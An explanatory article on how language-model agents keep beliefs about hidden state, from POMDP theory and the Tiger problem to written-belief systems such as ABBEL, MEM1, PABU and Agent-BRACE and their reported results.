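# Beliefs written in natural language: how AI agents built on language models keep them, and why they can be unreliable

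## What a belief state is and what it means to write one in words

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations from an environment and chooses actions there. In many current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. Other software gives the model a prompt describing the task and the events so far, carries out the action the model writes, and returns the result to the model. That result rarely shows everything that matters. For example, an agent repairing a program sees the files it has opened and the error messages it has triggered but not the bug, and an agent playing Wordle sees coloured tiles but not the hidden word. To choose well, such an agent needs to estimate the facts it cannot see, and researchers call that estimate a belief.

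In the 1960s, control theorists defined a belief exactly, as a probability for each possible state of the world. Many agents built on language models keep a looser kind of belief, a passage of prose that the model rewrites after each observation and reads before each action. Some researchers think plain prose is good enough, some want the text to state how certain each claim is, and others would have a separate program compute the probabilities and give them to the model. The older theory is useful whichever of them is right, because it defines what a perfect belief would be.

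### The mathematical model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. Its movements sometimes fail, its sensors sometimes misread junctions, and many corridors look alike. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. It needs to remember what it has done and seen to narrow down where it can be.

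The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the environment. The agent never sees the current state directly, so it is a hidden state.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
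- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the set of possible observations.
- Z(o | s′, a), the observation probabilities: the chance of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the environment reached that state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

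The agent's history is the full list of its actions and observations: a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂ and so on up to the latest observation. Its belief state, b, assigns each state s the probability b(s) that the environment is now in s, given that history. The probabilities add up to 1.

When the agent takes an action a and then observes o, it can compute its new belief from the old one without going back over the history. The computation has two steps. The agent first predicts where the action has left the environment:

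p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, and the sum runs over all the states from which the environment could have reached s′. The agent then corrects the prediction in the light of what it observed:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · p(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) · p(x)

The numerator raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers the others. The denominator sums over every state x to give the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs b′ add up to 1. This update applies Bayes' rule once per step.

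Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example. A corridor has four squares in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look identical. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west; a move into an end wall leaves it in place. At the start the agent is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east, the prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The agent does not see the goal, so the correction step sets the third number to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the agent assigns a probability of 0.74 to square 4, so it knows roughly where it is even though it has never seen the goal.

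The procedure is easy to get wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026, *Belief-State Engine*) built a program that carries it out for a language model, and they admit that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally left out the prediction step. Without that step, the result is wrong whenever an action can change the state.

### Why the belief state is enough

A summary of the history is sufficient if it keeps everything the agent needs to act well. A correctly computed belief state is sufficient, so an agent that has one can discard its history. Kaelbling and colleagues write that further data about past actions or observations would reveal nothing more about the current state, and so would not raise the expected reward. They credit this result to earlier work, including Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

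Kaelbling and colleagues argue that, in general, an agent can't replace a full set of probabilities with only the single most probable state. An agent that is lost should read a map or ask for directions, but it can't tell that it is lost from its best guess alone.

A summary can be sufficient without being a list of probabilities. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) consider any summary that an agent updates from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. They give two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by acting on the summary alone. The summary must predict both the immediate reward of each action and its own next value as accurately as the full history does. (The second condition holds if the summary predicts the next observation that accurately.) The belief state meets both conditions, but a window of the last few observations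 generally doesn't. A paragraph that a model keeps rewriting is also a summary of this kind, so the theory doesn't rule out prose, which would be sufficient if it met both conditions.

### What exact updating demands

An agent can apply the update formulas only if it knows T and Z, which describe how the environment behaves and how observations arise from it. Sinha and Mahajan call this one of the two main limitations of belief states, the other being how much computation they require. For a language-model agent browsing the web or fixing software, nobody has written T and Z down. *PABU* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to keep text beliefs, starts from the problem that neither the dynamics of the environment nor the best mapping from history to belief is known in practice. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a language model acts better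 with an explicit belief to consult. The researchers specified the states and both update steps by hand for simple text environments, and they do not offer this as a method that would scale.

Even when the probabilities are known, the computation can be large. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, write that a belief state typically grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. Thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possible states, each with its own probability. Facts that start out independent soon become correlated, so they can't simply be tracked separately. In one of Boyen and Koller's examples, all the variables are correlated by the third time step, even though there are only a few direct links between them.

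Choosing the best action given a belief is even harder. Kaelbling and colleagues report that their exact planning algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Everyone who works on large problems therefore approximates, and a belief that a language model writes in prose is an unusually informal approximation.

Boyen and Koller prove that, under certain conditions, small approximation errors do not accumulate from step to step. If randomness in the environment means that two different starting states can lead to the same next state, the prediction step brings a wrong belief and a right one closer together. The mixing rate, γ, is the smallest overlap between the destinations of any two states. They show that each prediction step multiplies the distance between the two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. They measure this distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of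 how badly one distribution approximates another.

This is reassuring for a factory process whose state keeps changing at random, but much less so when the hidden fact never changes, like the secret word in a game of Wordle. In that case γ is zero, and prediction does not reduce the error. The theorem also assumes that the agent applies the true T and Z at every step and makes errors only when it compresses the answer, which nobody can assume of a language model rewriting a paragraph.

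### The Tiger problem

The best-known small example of a POMDP shows what information a compressed belief can lose. In Kaelbling and colleagues' description, an agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random.

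Let p be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. The agent starts at p = 0.5. After one sound on the left, p is 0.85. A second sound on the left gives

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

The expected value of opening the right-hand door is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. The table shows this value for several histories.

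| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, right, left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |

Opening the door has an expected reward of zero at p = 100/110, or about 0.91. If the agent has only one decision left, the threshold for opening is slightly lower, at 0.90, because the alternative is to listen, which has a reward of −1. A belief of 0.85 is below both thresholds, and a belief of 0.97 is above both.

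Listening at a belief of 0.85 is even more worthwhile when the agent has more decisions to make. There is a 74.5% chance that the next sound will also come from the left, which would raise the belief to 0.97. An agent with two decisions left expects about +3.7 if it listens now and opens the door only when the second sound agrees, compared with −7.5 if it opens the door now and then listens. Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent that plays indefinitely should keep listening until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

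Suppose that the agent records its belief as the sentence "the tiger is probably on the left". The sentence is true whether the probability is 0.85 or 0.97, but the agent should listen again at 0.85 and open the right-hand door at 0.97. The expected reward of opening differs by about 13 points between the two, which is more than the whole prize. An agent that has only this sentence to go on cannot follow the best rule. If it always opens the door when it reads the sentence, it opens too early, after one sound, and if it always listens, it never opens the door at all. The sentence fails Sinha and Mahajan's first condition because it does not determine the expected reward of opening.

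The fault is in this sentence rather than in language itself, because "Two more sounds on the left than on the right" is also plain English, contains no probability, and is sufficient. In this game the belief depends only on the lead, so the histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" have the same numbers in the table.

But the second sentence is enough only for a reader who knows how reliable listening is. Kaelbling and colleagues also solve a version in which sounds are correct 65% of the time, and the agent must wait for a lead of five before opening a door. A lead of two would give a belief of only about 0.78, and opening the door would be worth −14.7. So a good written belief depends on background knowledge that the text may never mention.

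### What changes when a language model does the remembering

The agent in the Tiger problem can keep p from one sound to the next, but a language model has nowhere to keep a belief between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface to its models as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies will also store a conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to send it again, but the model must still receive the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for it as such. In *Position*, a paper arguing that people should not treat language-model agents as normal agents, Perrier and Bennett (2025) stress that adding context in this way only carries text forward and leaves the underlying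 model stateless.

This leaves two ways for the model to have a belief when it chooses an action. In a full-history agent, the software puts the full history into every prompt, and the model works out what is true afresh each time. Alternatively, the software can carry forward a shorter text that states the conclusions reached so far.

A prompt that contains the full history leaves nothing out, at least until the history outgrows the model's input limit. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that the model must still work out the probabilities from the raw text on every call, and that it does so unreliably. They add that two histories, such as "left, left" and "left, right, left, left", can justify the same belief but produce different prompts. A model will not necessarily respond to both in the same way.

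*ABBEL* (2025) describes the alternative as a loop. The belief begins as a stock sentence: "This is the start of the game. No beliefs right now." The model reads the instructions and the current belief and picks an action, and the environment returns an observation. The model then reads the old belief, the action and the observation, and writes a new belief that replaces the old one. PABU uses a single model to update the belief and choose actions, while *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to maintain the belief as a set of short, separate claims and another to act on it.

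Like the Bayes update, the loop takes an old belief, an action and an observation and produces a new belief, but it doesn't use a formula to do so. The model applies whatever assumptions it has about T and Z implicitly, as it writes.

### Three things called "belief"

The word "belief" now covers three different things, and papers on language-model agents do not always keep them apart.

The belief state is the set of probabilities that the history justifies, given how the environment actually works. It is defined even if nobody computes it. In the Tiger problem, after two sounds on the left, the belief state gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, whatever the agent has written down.

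The written belief is text. It can be vague or mistaken, and it can contain things that don't belong in a belief state, such as plans and reminders.

The internal belief is information about the hidden state that researchers can decode from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. It may differ from what the model writes.

*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the belief justified by the full history, P(s | h), from the belief justified by a written summary of it, P(s | m), where s is the hidden state, h the history and m the summary. Because the model writes the summary from the history, the summary can lose information about the hidden state but can't add any. Suppose an agent writes "probably on the left" after a lead of one and also after a lead of two. A perfect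 reader who knew of this habit would settle on a probability between the correct values of 0.85 and 0.97, and so would be wrong in both cases. This error comes from the summary itself, and a reader who misinterpreted the summary would add a separate error.

For the engineering questions, the thin, technical sense of belief is enough, and it doesn't require a view on whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary human sense. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges care with words like "belief" because these systems work so differently from people. A simple chatbot, for example, cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan also thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as engineers add capabilities to the bare model. An agent that acts, observes the result and revises its notes has some of these capabilities, so it calls for somewhat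 less caution.

### How a written belief can pass or fail

Separating the three kinds of belief lets us ask five questions about an agent's notes that are more precise than whether they are "good". A written belief can pass on one question and fail on another.

A written belief is sufficient if an agent that reads only that text can act as well as it could with the whole history. The obvious test is to compare it with an agent that has the full history, but a tie does not prove that the text left out nothing useful, because the full-history agent may use the history badly.

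Stability means that a claim keeps its meaning when no new evidence bears on it. The model rewrites its notes at every step, and the rewriting should not change what a claim means. If "two more sounds on the left than on the right" turns into "the tiger is on the left" after ten rewrites, the agent has become certain without hearing anything new.

Correct updating requires the belief to change by the right amount when evidence arrives. An agent at 0.85 that hears a sound on the right should return to 0.5. If it only drops to 0.8, it has given the new sound too little weight, and if it swings to 0.15, it has forgotten the first sound. Notes that never change are stable but fail this test. Where the text gives probabilities, researchers can also check whether they are calibrated, meaning that claims the agent puts at 85% turn out true about 85% of the time.

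Whether an agent's notes match its internal beliefs matters to anyone who reads them to understand or supervise the agent. A note can describe the environment accurately and still be a poor guide to what the model will do, if the model selects its actions using other information. Researchers test for a match with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from the model's activations.

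The remaining test is whether the agent acts on its belief. The belief-action gap is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief. For example, an agent with one decision left in the Tiger problem might correctly write that the chance of a tiger on the left is 85%, then open the right-hand door. Opening that door has an expected value of −6.5 and listening is worth −1, so the gap is 5.5 points. Improving the note would not close the gap, because the note is already correct.

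## The case for beliefs in plain language

Computing a belief state exactly requires a list of every state the environment could be in. The Tiger problem has only two states, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons a customer's laptop might not start. An AI agent on a support line still needs a belief about the cause, and it can write one in plain language, such as "the charger works on another laptop, so the fault is probably in the battery or the charging port". If the customer then mentions spilled coffee, the agent can add that as a possible cause, even if no designer thought to include it.

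That sentence also uses knowledge that the agent never had to gather. The model's training text contains a lot about laptops, which gives it a rough sense of which faults are common and what symptoms they cause. This replaces the explicit probabilities in an exact update. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, add that a designer can put any prior knowledge into words, whereas conventional Bayesian methods tend to use the few families of distributions that are easy to update.

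Beliefs in plain text are also easy to read and correct. If the agent wrongly believes that the battery caused a fault, a supervisor can fix the belief by editing a sentence. A belief can also stay short while the agent's history grows. A long history takes more computing time and memory, as Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEM1*. It may also be longer than the inputs the model was trained on, and its irrelevant passages make it harder for the model to use the relevant ones.

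Defenders of plain text only have to claim that it is more useful to the agent than the raw history, not that it matches an exact belief state.

### From logical facts to sentences

Programs had explicit beliefs long before language models. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, a programmer gives an agent beliefs about the world, desires it might pursue and intentions it has committed to. Languages such as AgentSpeak(L) express the beliefs as logical facts, such as locked(kitchen_door), and the agent runs a plan only when the plan's conditions match those facts. This makes the agent's behaviour predictable and easy to explain. But the programmer must choose the vocabulary in advance, and a fact written in any other form won't match any plan's conditions.

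Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, combine the BDI architecture with natural language processing, partly to help developers who are not specialists in AI. *Sequential Planning in Large Partially Observable Environments guided by LLMs* (2023) keeps some of the vocabulary of logic but uses two language models. The first reads the record of actions and observations and writes "belief axioms". The second reads these axioms together with the environment's fixed rules and produces a plan. The first model can also use belief axioms from similar environments. Despite their name, these axioms are text written by a model, and the second model has to interpret them as it would any other text.

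### The loop, and what each step can lose

The loop can go wrong when software turns the environment's output into text, when the model rewrites its belief, or when the model chooses an action.

The simplest way to produce the text is to fill in a template. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) built a game in which agents search rooms for bombs. A program takes facts from the game engine, such as the contents of the current room, and inserts them into fixed sentences. The resulting text is accurate, but it can't include anything the template has no slot for.

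A robot with a camera needs something more flexible, such as an image-captioning model, whose captions have no fixed slots. But the model may overlook or misname an object, and later steps cannot recover what the caption left out. In Sun et al.'s *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotics Tasks*, a language model has a robot collect missing information, infers the state from the resulting observations, and directs the robot's next actions.

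Some models can read images directly, but this doesn't reliably help. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on puzzle and navigation games, scoring them from 0 to 1. Adding a picture to the text raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 0.30 to 0.60 on one navigation task but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.47 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The paper did not test captions.

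The designer must also choose between sentences and symbols. *Evaluating LLM Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compared observations written in natural language, in structured symbols and in a mixture of both. In a similar comparison, Wong and colleagues found that natural language was the most reliable format. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 when sentences described the pegs, 0.27 with a dictionary of lists and 0.22 with a matrix. The matrix used −1 to mark an empty place, and models sometimes mistook it for a disk.

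The dictionary raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.33 to 0.45, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wong and colleagues suggest that models trained more on code and structured output read such formats better. If so, prose may have less of an advantage with the strongest current models, which they did not test.

In the second step, the model can leave out something it will need later. In one game, the agent must collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. Llama 3.1 8B wrote in its summary that it did not yet have the message and that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby, but it left out how far away each one was. In other games, weaker models recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and some then treated the task as finished and stopped early.

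To measure how much flaws in the models' summaries hurt performance, Wong and colleagues replaced the models' own summaries of the Tower of Hanoi with perfect ones from the game program. The puzzle is an easy case because all of it is visible and a player needs to know only the current arrangement of the disks. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with perfect summaries. Its own summaries were therefore more useful than the full history, but they gave only about two-thirds of the improvement that perfect summaries did.

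The much smaller LLaVA-Phi3 scored 0.20, 0.16 and 0 under the same conditions. It had a perfect summary but could not use it, which is a failure of the third step. Models can also choose actions that contradict their reasoning. LLaVA-7B, for example, reasoned that it should move a disk from peg A to peg B and then selected the move from B to A.

Rewriting can make a model work out what its information implies, even though it adds no information about the environment. In one of the navigation games, where the agent has to find an object and pick it up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded in 24% of attempts with a text summary and in 68% when it also drew a map out of text characters. When a program supplied a correct map instead, the model succeeded in only 16%. Wong and colleagues conclude that drawing the map forces the model to reason about where things are, although they acknowledge that the program's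 map may have been in an unfamiliar format. This result supports written beliefs, but it also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because an agent that does better with a written belief may be benefiting from the extra reasoning and not from the record.

### Three agents and five bombs

Li and colleagues published an early test of written beliefs. In their test, three agents search five connected rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the team must cut its coloured wires in the right order, and each agent carries cutters for only two of the three colours. In each round an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb or cut a wire, and can also send the others a message. It sees the contents of its own room and knows where its teammates are, but learns what they have found only if they report it. Each correct cut earns 10 points, for a maximum of 90, and the game lasts at most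 30 rounds.

Each agent's prompt contained the rules and the last two rounds. In one condition, the agent also had to update a written belief after every observation. The researchers supplied a starting version but no instructions on how to update it. It had headings for the agents' locations, the connections between rooms, the cutters each agent held and what was known about each bomb, with entries such as "Details currently unknown."

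| Team | Average score | Average rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | – |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with a written belief | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Agents trained on this game | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Conventional planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |

GPT-4 defused every bomb with or without a written belief, but it needed fewer than half as many rounds with one. It also made half as many invalid moves, such as walking to a room that was not adjacent. Its performance was then close to that of agents trained on the game for 45 million steps. The planner was still twice as fast, but it directed all three agents centrally, with perfect sharing of information.

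The belief also helped the agents keep track of what they and others knew. Li and colleagues asked them questions during the game, and human annotators marked the answers. Accuracy rose from 80% to 97% on questions about an agent's own knowledge and from 60% to 80% on questions about a teammate's. On harder questions, about what a teammate believed the agent knew, it rose only from 64% to 69%.

Each condition had only three trials. The difference of 16 rounds is much larger than the variation between trials, so it is unlikely to be luck, but three trials are too few to estimate how large the benefit usually is.

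The reason the belief helped is less clear. The team without one could remember only two rounds, so the experiment shows that a written belief is better than a very short memory, but not whether it is better than the full history. The belief also repeated the map and the list of cutters close to where the model chose its action. Li and colleagues observed that the models often overlooked these facts when they appeared only at the start of a long prompt, and think the reminder helped.

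The starting version also weakens the experiment as evidence for open-ended beliefs. It was in English, but it already had a numbered entry for each of the five bombs. The designers had listed most of what there was to know, so the agents mainly had to fill in the entries.

### Uncertainty in words

Arumugam and Griffiths study agents that don't know some fixed fact about their environment, such as the code that opens a lock. The written belief has to describe not only what the agent knows but also how uncertain it is about the rest. The researchers call this text a posterior, the statistical term for a belief after seeing the evidence, but acknowledge that it is not a true probability distribution.

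They took an existing algorithm called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning and gave each part of it to a separate language model:

1. One model reads the belief and writes a specific guess that is consistent with it, for example that the hidden word is a particular word.
2. Another model acts for a whole episode as if that guess were correct.
3. A third model reads the old belief and the record of the episode, and writes a new belief.

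None of the prompts include an instruction to explore, but the agent still does. While the belief leaves many possibilities open, the guesses vary, so the agent tries different things. The guesses vary less as the belief narrows.

The researchers measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best possible play. On a lock with 720 possible codes (20 trials) and a version of Wordle (40 trials), their agent had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents. In Wordle, the best rival design was not significantly better than their agent running on the weaker GPT-4o, even when the rival used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their agent also adapted the form of its beliefs to the problem. With GPT-4o, it tended to list every remaining code for the lock, but in Wordle, where there were too many candidates to list, it kept track of letters and positions.

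A customer-service task comes closest to the laptop example. The agent has 20 turns in which to ask a simulated customer questions or suggest solutions. At first GPT-4o wrote the initial belief itself, listing possible causes that no designer had supplied and guessing a probability for each. The list sometimes omitted the true cause, which the algorithm has no explicit way to handle, but no rival did significantly better. When the researchers made sure that the list included the true solution, without telling the agent which one it was, their agent far outperformed the others.

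The approach had more trouble when the results of actions were partly random. In a game called RiverSwim, the agent can collect a small reward downstream or swim towards a large reward upstream, against a current that usually holds it back. On a river with three positions, GPT-4o mostly failed to learn the best strategy, while the reasoning model o1-mini did about as well as a conventional program. o1-mini also failed when the river had four positions.

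Arumugam and Griffiths trace part of this failure to how the initial belief was expressed. It described the agent's uncertainty as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to turn counts of past events into probabilities. A conventional program would apply the distribution's formula every time, but the prompt gave the model only the name. The model kept the counts correctly, yet its guesses continued to give non-negligible probability to movements that never happened. It also planned badly even when its guesses were accurate. The researchers expect better models to solve these problems. Current models are far more capable than o1-mini, so they may no longer fail at four positions.

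### Training a model to keep the right things

The agents in these experiments ran on existing models, with only a prompt explaining how to maintain a belief. Later systems use models trained to do this.

On each turn in MEM1, the model writes a passage that combines the facts it has gathered with its reasoning about what to do next. It then sends a search query or gives its answer. When the search results arrive, the model writes a new passage from the old one, the query and the results, and the software deletes the older material. As in ABBEL, the prompt stays short no matter how long the task lasts.

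Zhou and colleagues trained this behaviour by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers but not for brevity. Because the software deletes the old material, a model that fails to copy down a fact it needs will tend to get the answer wrong, which training discourages.

MEM1, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on pairs of questions that it had to research together, then tested on up to 16 at once. The comparison was Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice the size that kept its full history. With two questions, the larger model averaged slightly more correct answers, 0.73 to MEM1's 0.71. With 16 questions, MEM1 averaged 1.97 correct answers and the larger model 0.57. MEM1's longest prompts were about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 3,800 for the larger model, and it finished in less than a third of the time. Still, 1.97 out of 16 is only 12%, so both models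 failed to answer most of the questions correctly.

Part of this advantage came from the short prompt alone. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.17 correct answers out of 16 with its full history and 0.40 with MEM1's prompt and deletions. The rest came with training. None of the full-history agents in the comparison had trained on the same pairs of questions, so the results don't show how well a full-history agent would do after the same training.

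Deleting the history can harm an agent that hasn't been trained to work without it. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-4o's average reward fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when Zhou and colleagues deleted its history the way MEM1 does. A version of MEM1 trained on the site earned 70.9, about the same as a trained agent nearly twice its size that used prompts three times as long. But this training needs tasks whose answers a program can check, so it can't be used for many of the open-ended problems where plain language seems most attractive.

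*PABU* avoids rewriting most of the agent's belief. The belief contains the user's request, a short description of the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and a selection of past observations. At each step, the model uses a single response to decide whether to keep the latest observation, state which stage it has reached, and pick an action. *PABU* stores the selected observations instead of summarizing them, so repeated paraphrasing can't distort them. The belief includes attempted actions because an agent that remembered only its stage might repeat a failed action.

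The training data came from successful runs of earlier agents. Another language model marked the essential actions, described the stage each one completed, and identified the observations the agent would need later. Where the original agent had wasted a step, the training data had the next essential action instead.

The resulting agent completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, which included household tasks, science experiments and word games. The best previous agent trained on the same runs completed 65.4%. The difference is 15.6 percentage points; the 23.9% improvement that *PABU* reports is relative. Success rose from 42.0% to 85.5% on the science tasks but fell from 60% to 35% on questions about the weather.

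A separate test on household tasks, with a model of only one billion parameters, shows how much of the improvement came from the belief itself.

| What the model reads | Actions it learns from | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All original actions | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Full history | Essential actions only | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Full history | Wasted actions replaced | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
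| Written belief | Wasted actions replaced | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

Better training examples account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and the belief for the remaining 5.5. This comparison is the fairest of the three because, unlike in the bomb game and the MEM1 tests, the full-history agent received the same training. It suggests that an agent can do modestly better with a text belief than with the full history while reading half as much input, although the model also wrote about 70% more text to maintain the belief.

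The belief in *PABU* contains no probabilities, and each observation is either included or left out. *Agent-BRACE*, which has a model attach a level of confidence to each claim, later compared its results with those of MEM1 and PABU.

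## The case for stating how certain each belief is

*PABU* has no way to mark an observation as doubtful. Most prose summaries have the same problem in practice, because they record only one version of events. Suppose a household robot's notes read "The mug is in the left-hand cupboard." The robot may have seen the mug there a minute ago, or it may have guessed from where people usually keep mugs. If it guessed, it should be ready to look elsewhere, but nothing in the note indicates that the location is uncertain.

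*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An agent calls an online service, API X, and the calls keep timing out. The service may have failed permanently, or it may be refusing requests for a few minutes because it has received too many. If the agent writes "API X failed", its notes leave out the second explanation, and the agent has little reason to try again.

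Plain text can express uncertainty, as the notes in the bomb game and the customer-service task did, but a model writing freely can also leave it out. Two systems from May 2026, Agent-BRACE and BeliefMem, make a level of certainty part of the format.

Both assume that a model can say how sure it is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports this for strong models. The researchers inferred a model's belief about a case from many different answers, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace those answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary.

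### Claims with labels

In Agent-BRACE, the belief model reads the goal, its previous belief and the latest observation, then writes a list of short claims for a second model to act on. Each claim must contain one of seven labels, and the prompt defines each label by the kind of evidence that supports the claim.

| Label | When the model should use it |
|---|---|
| confirmed | The agent has observed it this turn |
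| almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| probable | The goal or a strong pattern suggests it |
| possible | The agent hasn't looked, but has some reason to believe it |
| unlikely | The agent has searched nearby and found no support for it |
| doubtful | There is evidence against it |
| unknown | There is no evidence |

The belief is not allowed to contain plans. In one game, the agent enters a pantry with a closed door to the south. The belief model marks the south exit as "possible" and the location of a cookbook as "unknown". After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes "confirmed" and the cookbook's location stays "unknown", so the belief shows the acting model what it still has to find.

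The researchers first trained the belief model to imitate notes written by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly so that it would learn the format. They then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The acting model earned a reward for completing the task, while the belief model's reward had five parts:

- **Tracking.** A third language model, the judge, compares the new belief with the old one and the latest observation. It multiplies the share of new facts that the belief includes by the share of claims that are not out of date. This discourages the model from missing news or keeping claims that the observation contradicts.
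- **Correctness.** The judge compares each claim with the true state of the game. A true claim with a suitable label earns 1, a true claim with a badly chosen label earns 0.5, and a false claim earns 0. This discourages invention and misplaced confidence.
- **Diversity.** The reward is highest when the model uses all seven labels equally often, so that it doesn't put the same safe label on everything.
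- **Success.** The model earns a bonus for the beliefs it wrote in games that the agent went on to win, which favours notes that are useful as well as accurate.
- **Format.** A belief that breaks the required format earns nothing at all, however well it does on the other four.

The total is format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) / 4.

Two of these parts can discourage honest notes. An agent that has seen everything relevant should mark every claim "confirmed", but it would then get no credit for diversity. The judge must also count a claim as incorrect if the underlying fact is false, whatever the claim's label. Read literally, this rule gives no credit to an agent that labels the claim "the door is unlocked" as "doubtful" when the door is locked.

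### What the labels add

The researchers tested Agent-BRACE on three kinds of game made with TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. In Quest, the agent finds and uses objects in the right order. In Treasure, it searches a maze for one object. In Cooking, it finds a recipe, gathers the ingredients and prepares the meal. They trained it only on easier Quest games, so Treasure and Cooking also test whether the skill carries over to other kinds of game.

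The main comparison was with a full-history agent that was trained by reinforcement learning to output actions directly. With Qwen2.5-3B, Agent-BRACE succeeded in 72.8% of games on average and the full-history agent in 58.3%. With the stronger Qwen3-4B, the averages were 79.3% and 74.0%. Agent-BRACE's prompts also stayed about the same length throughout a game, while the full-history agent's kept growing.

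But on Cooking, Agent-BRACE with Qwen3-4B succeeded in 69.0% of games, compared with 75.5% for the full-history agent. Qwen3-4B also averaged 69% on Cooking without any training, so Agent-BRACE did not improve its results there.

Agent-BRACE did better on average than both MEM1 and PABU. With Qwen3-4B, its lead over PABU came mostly from Cooking, where PABU succeeded in 32.5% of games. Agent-BRACE and PABU were close on Quest, at 88% and 83% over three runs. The researchers think PABU's stages of progress suit Cooking badly because Cooking's sub-goals don't follow a steady sequence.

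The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In the table, a frozen belief model is one that was not trained with reinforcement learning. The acting model was trained in every case.

| Belief model | Average success, Qwen2.5-3B | Average success, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, writes a plain summary | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Frozen, writes labelled claims | 51.3% | 56.7% |
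| Trained, uses two labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Trained, uses seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |

The researchers emphasise the difference between the first row and the last, about 34 points for each model. Part of that difference comes from training the belief model, and plain summaries could have benefited from training too. Comparing the two frozen models is fairer, and there labelled claims add 11 or 12 points. Some of that gain may come from the list format rather than the labels.

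In the last two rows, finer labels add 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other. Kaelbling and colleagues anticipated this in 1998, when they criticised planners that classed each fact as either known or unknown. An agent that is fairly sure of a lock's combination might reasonably try it before looking for better information, but such a planner cannot represent that degree of certainty.

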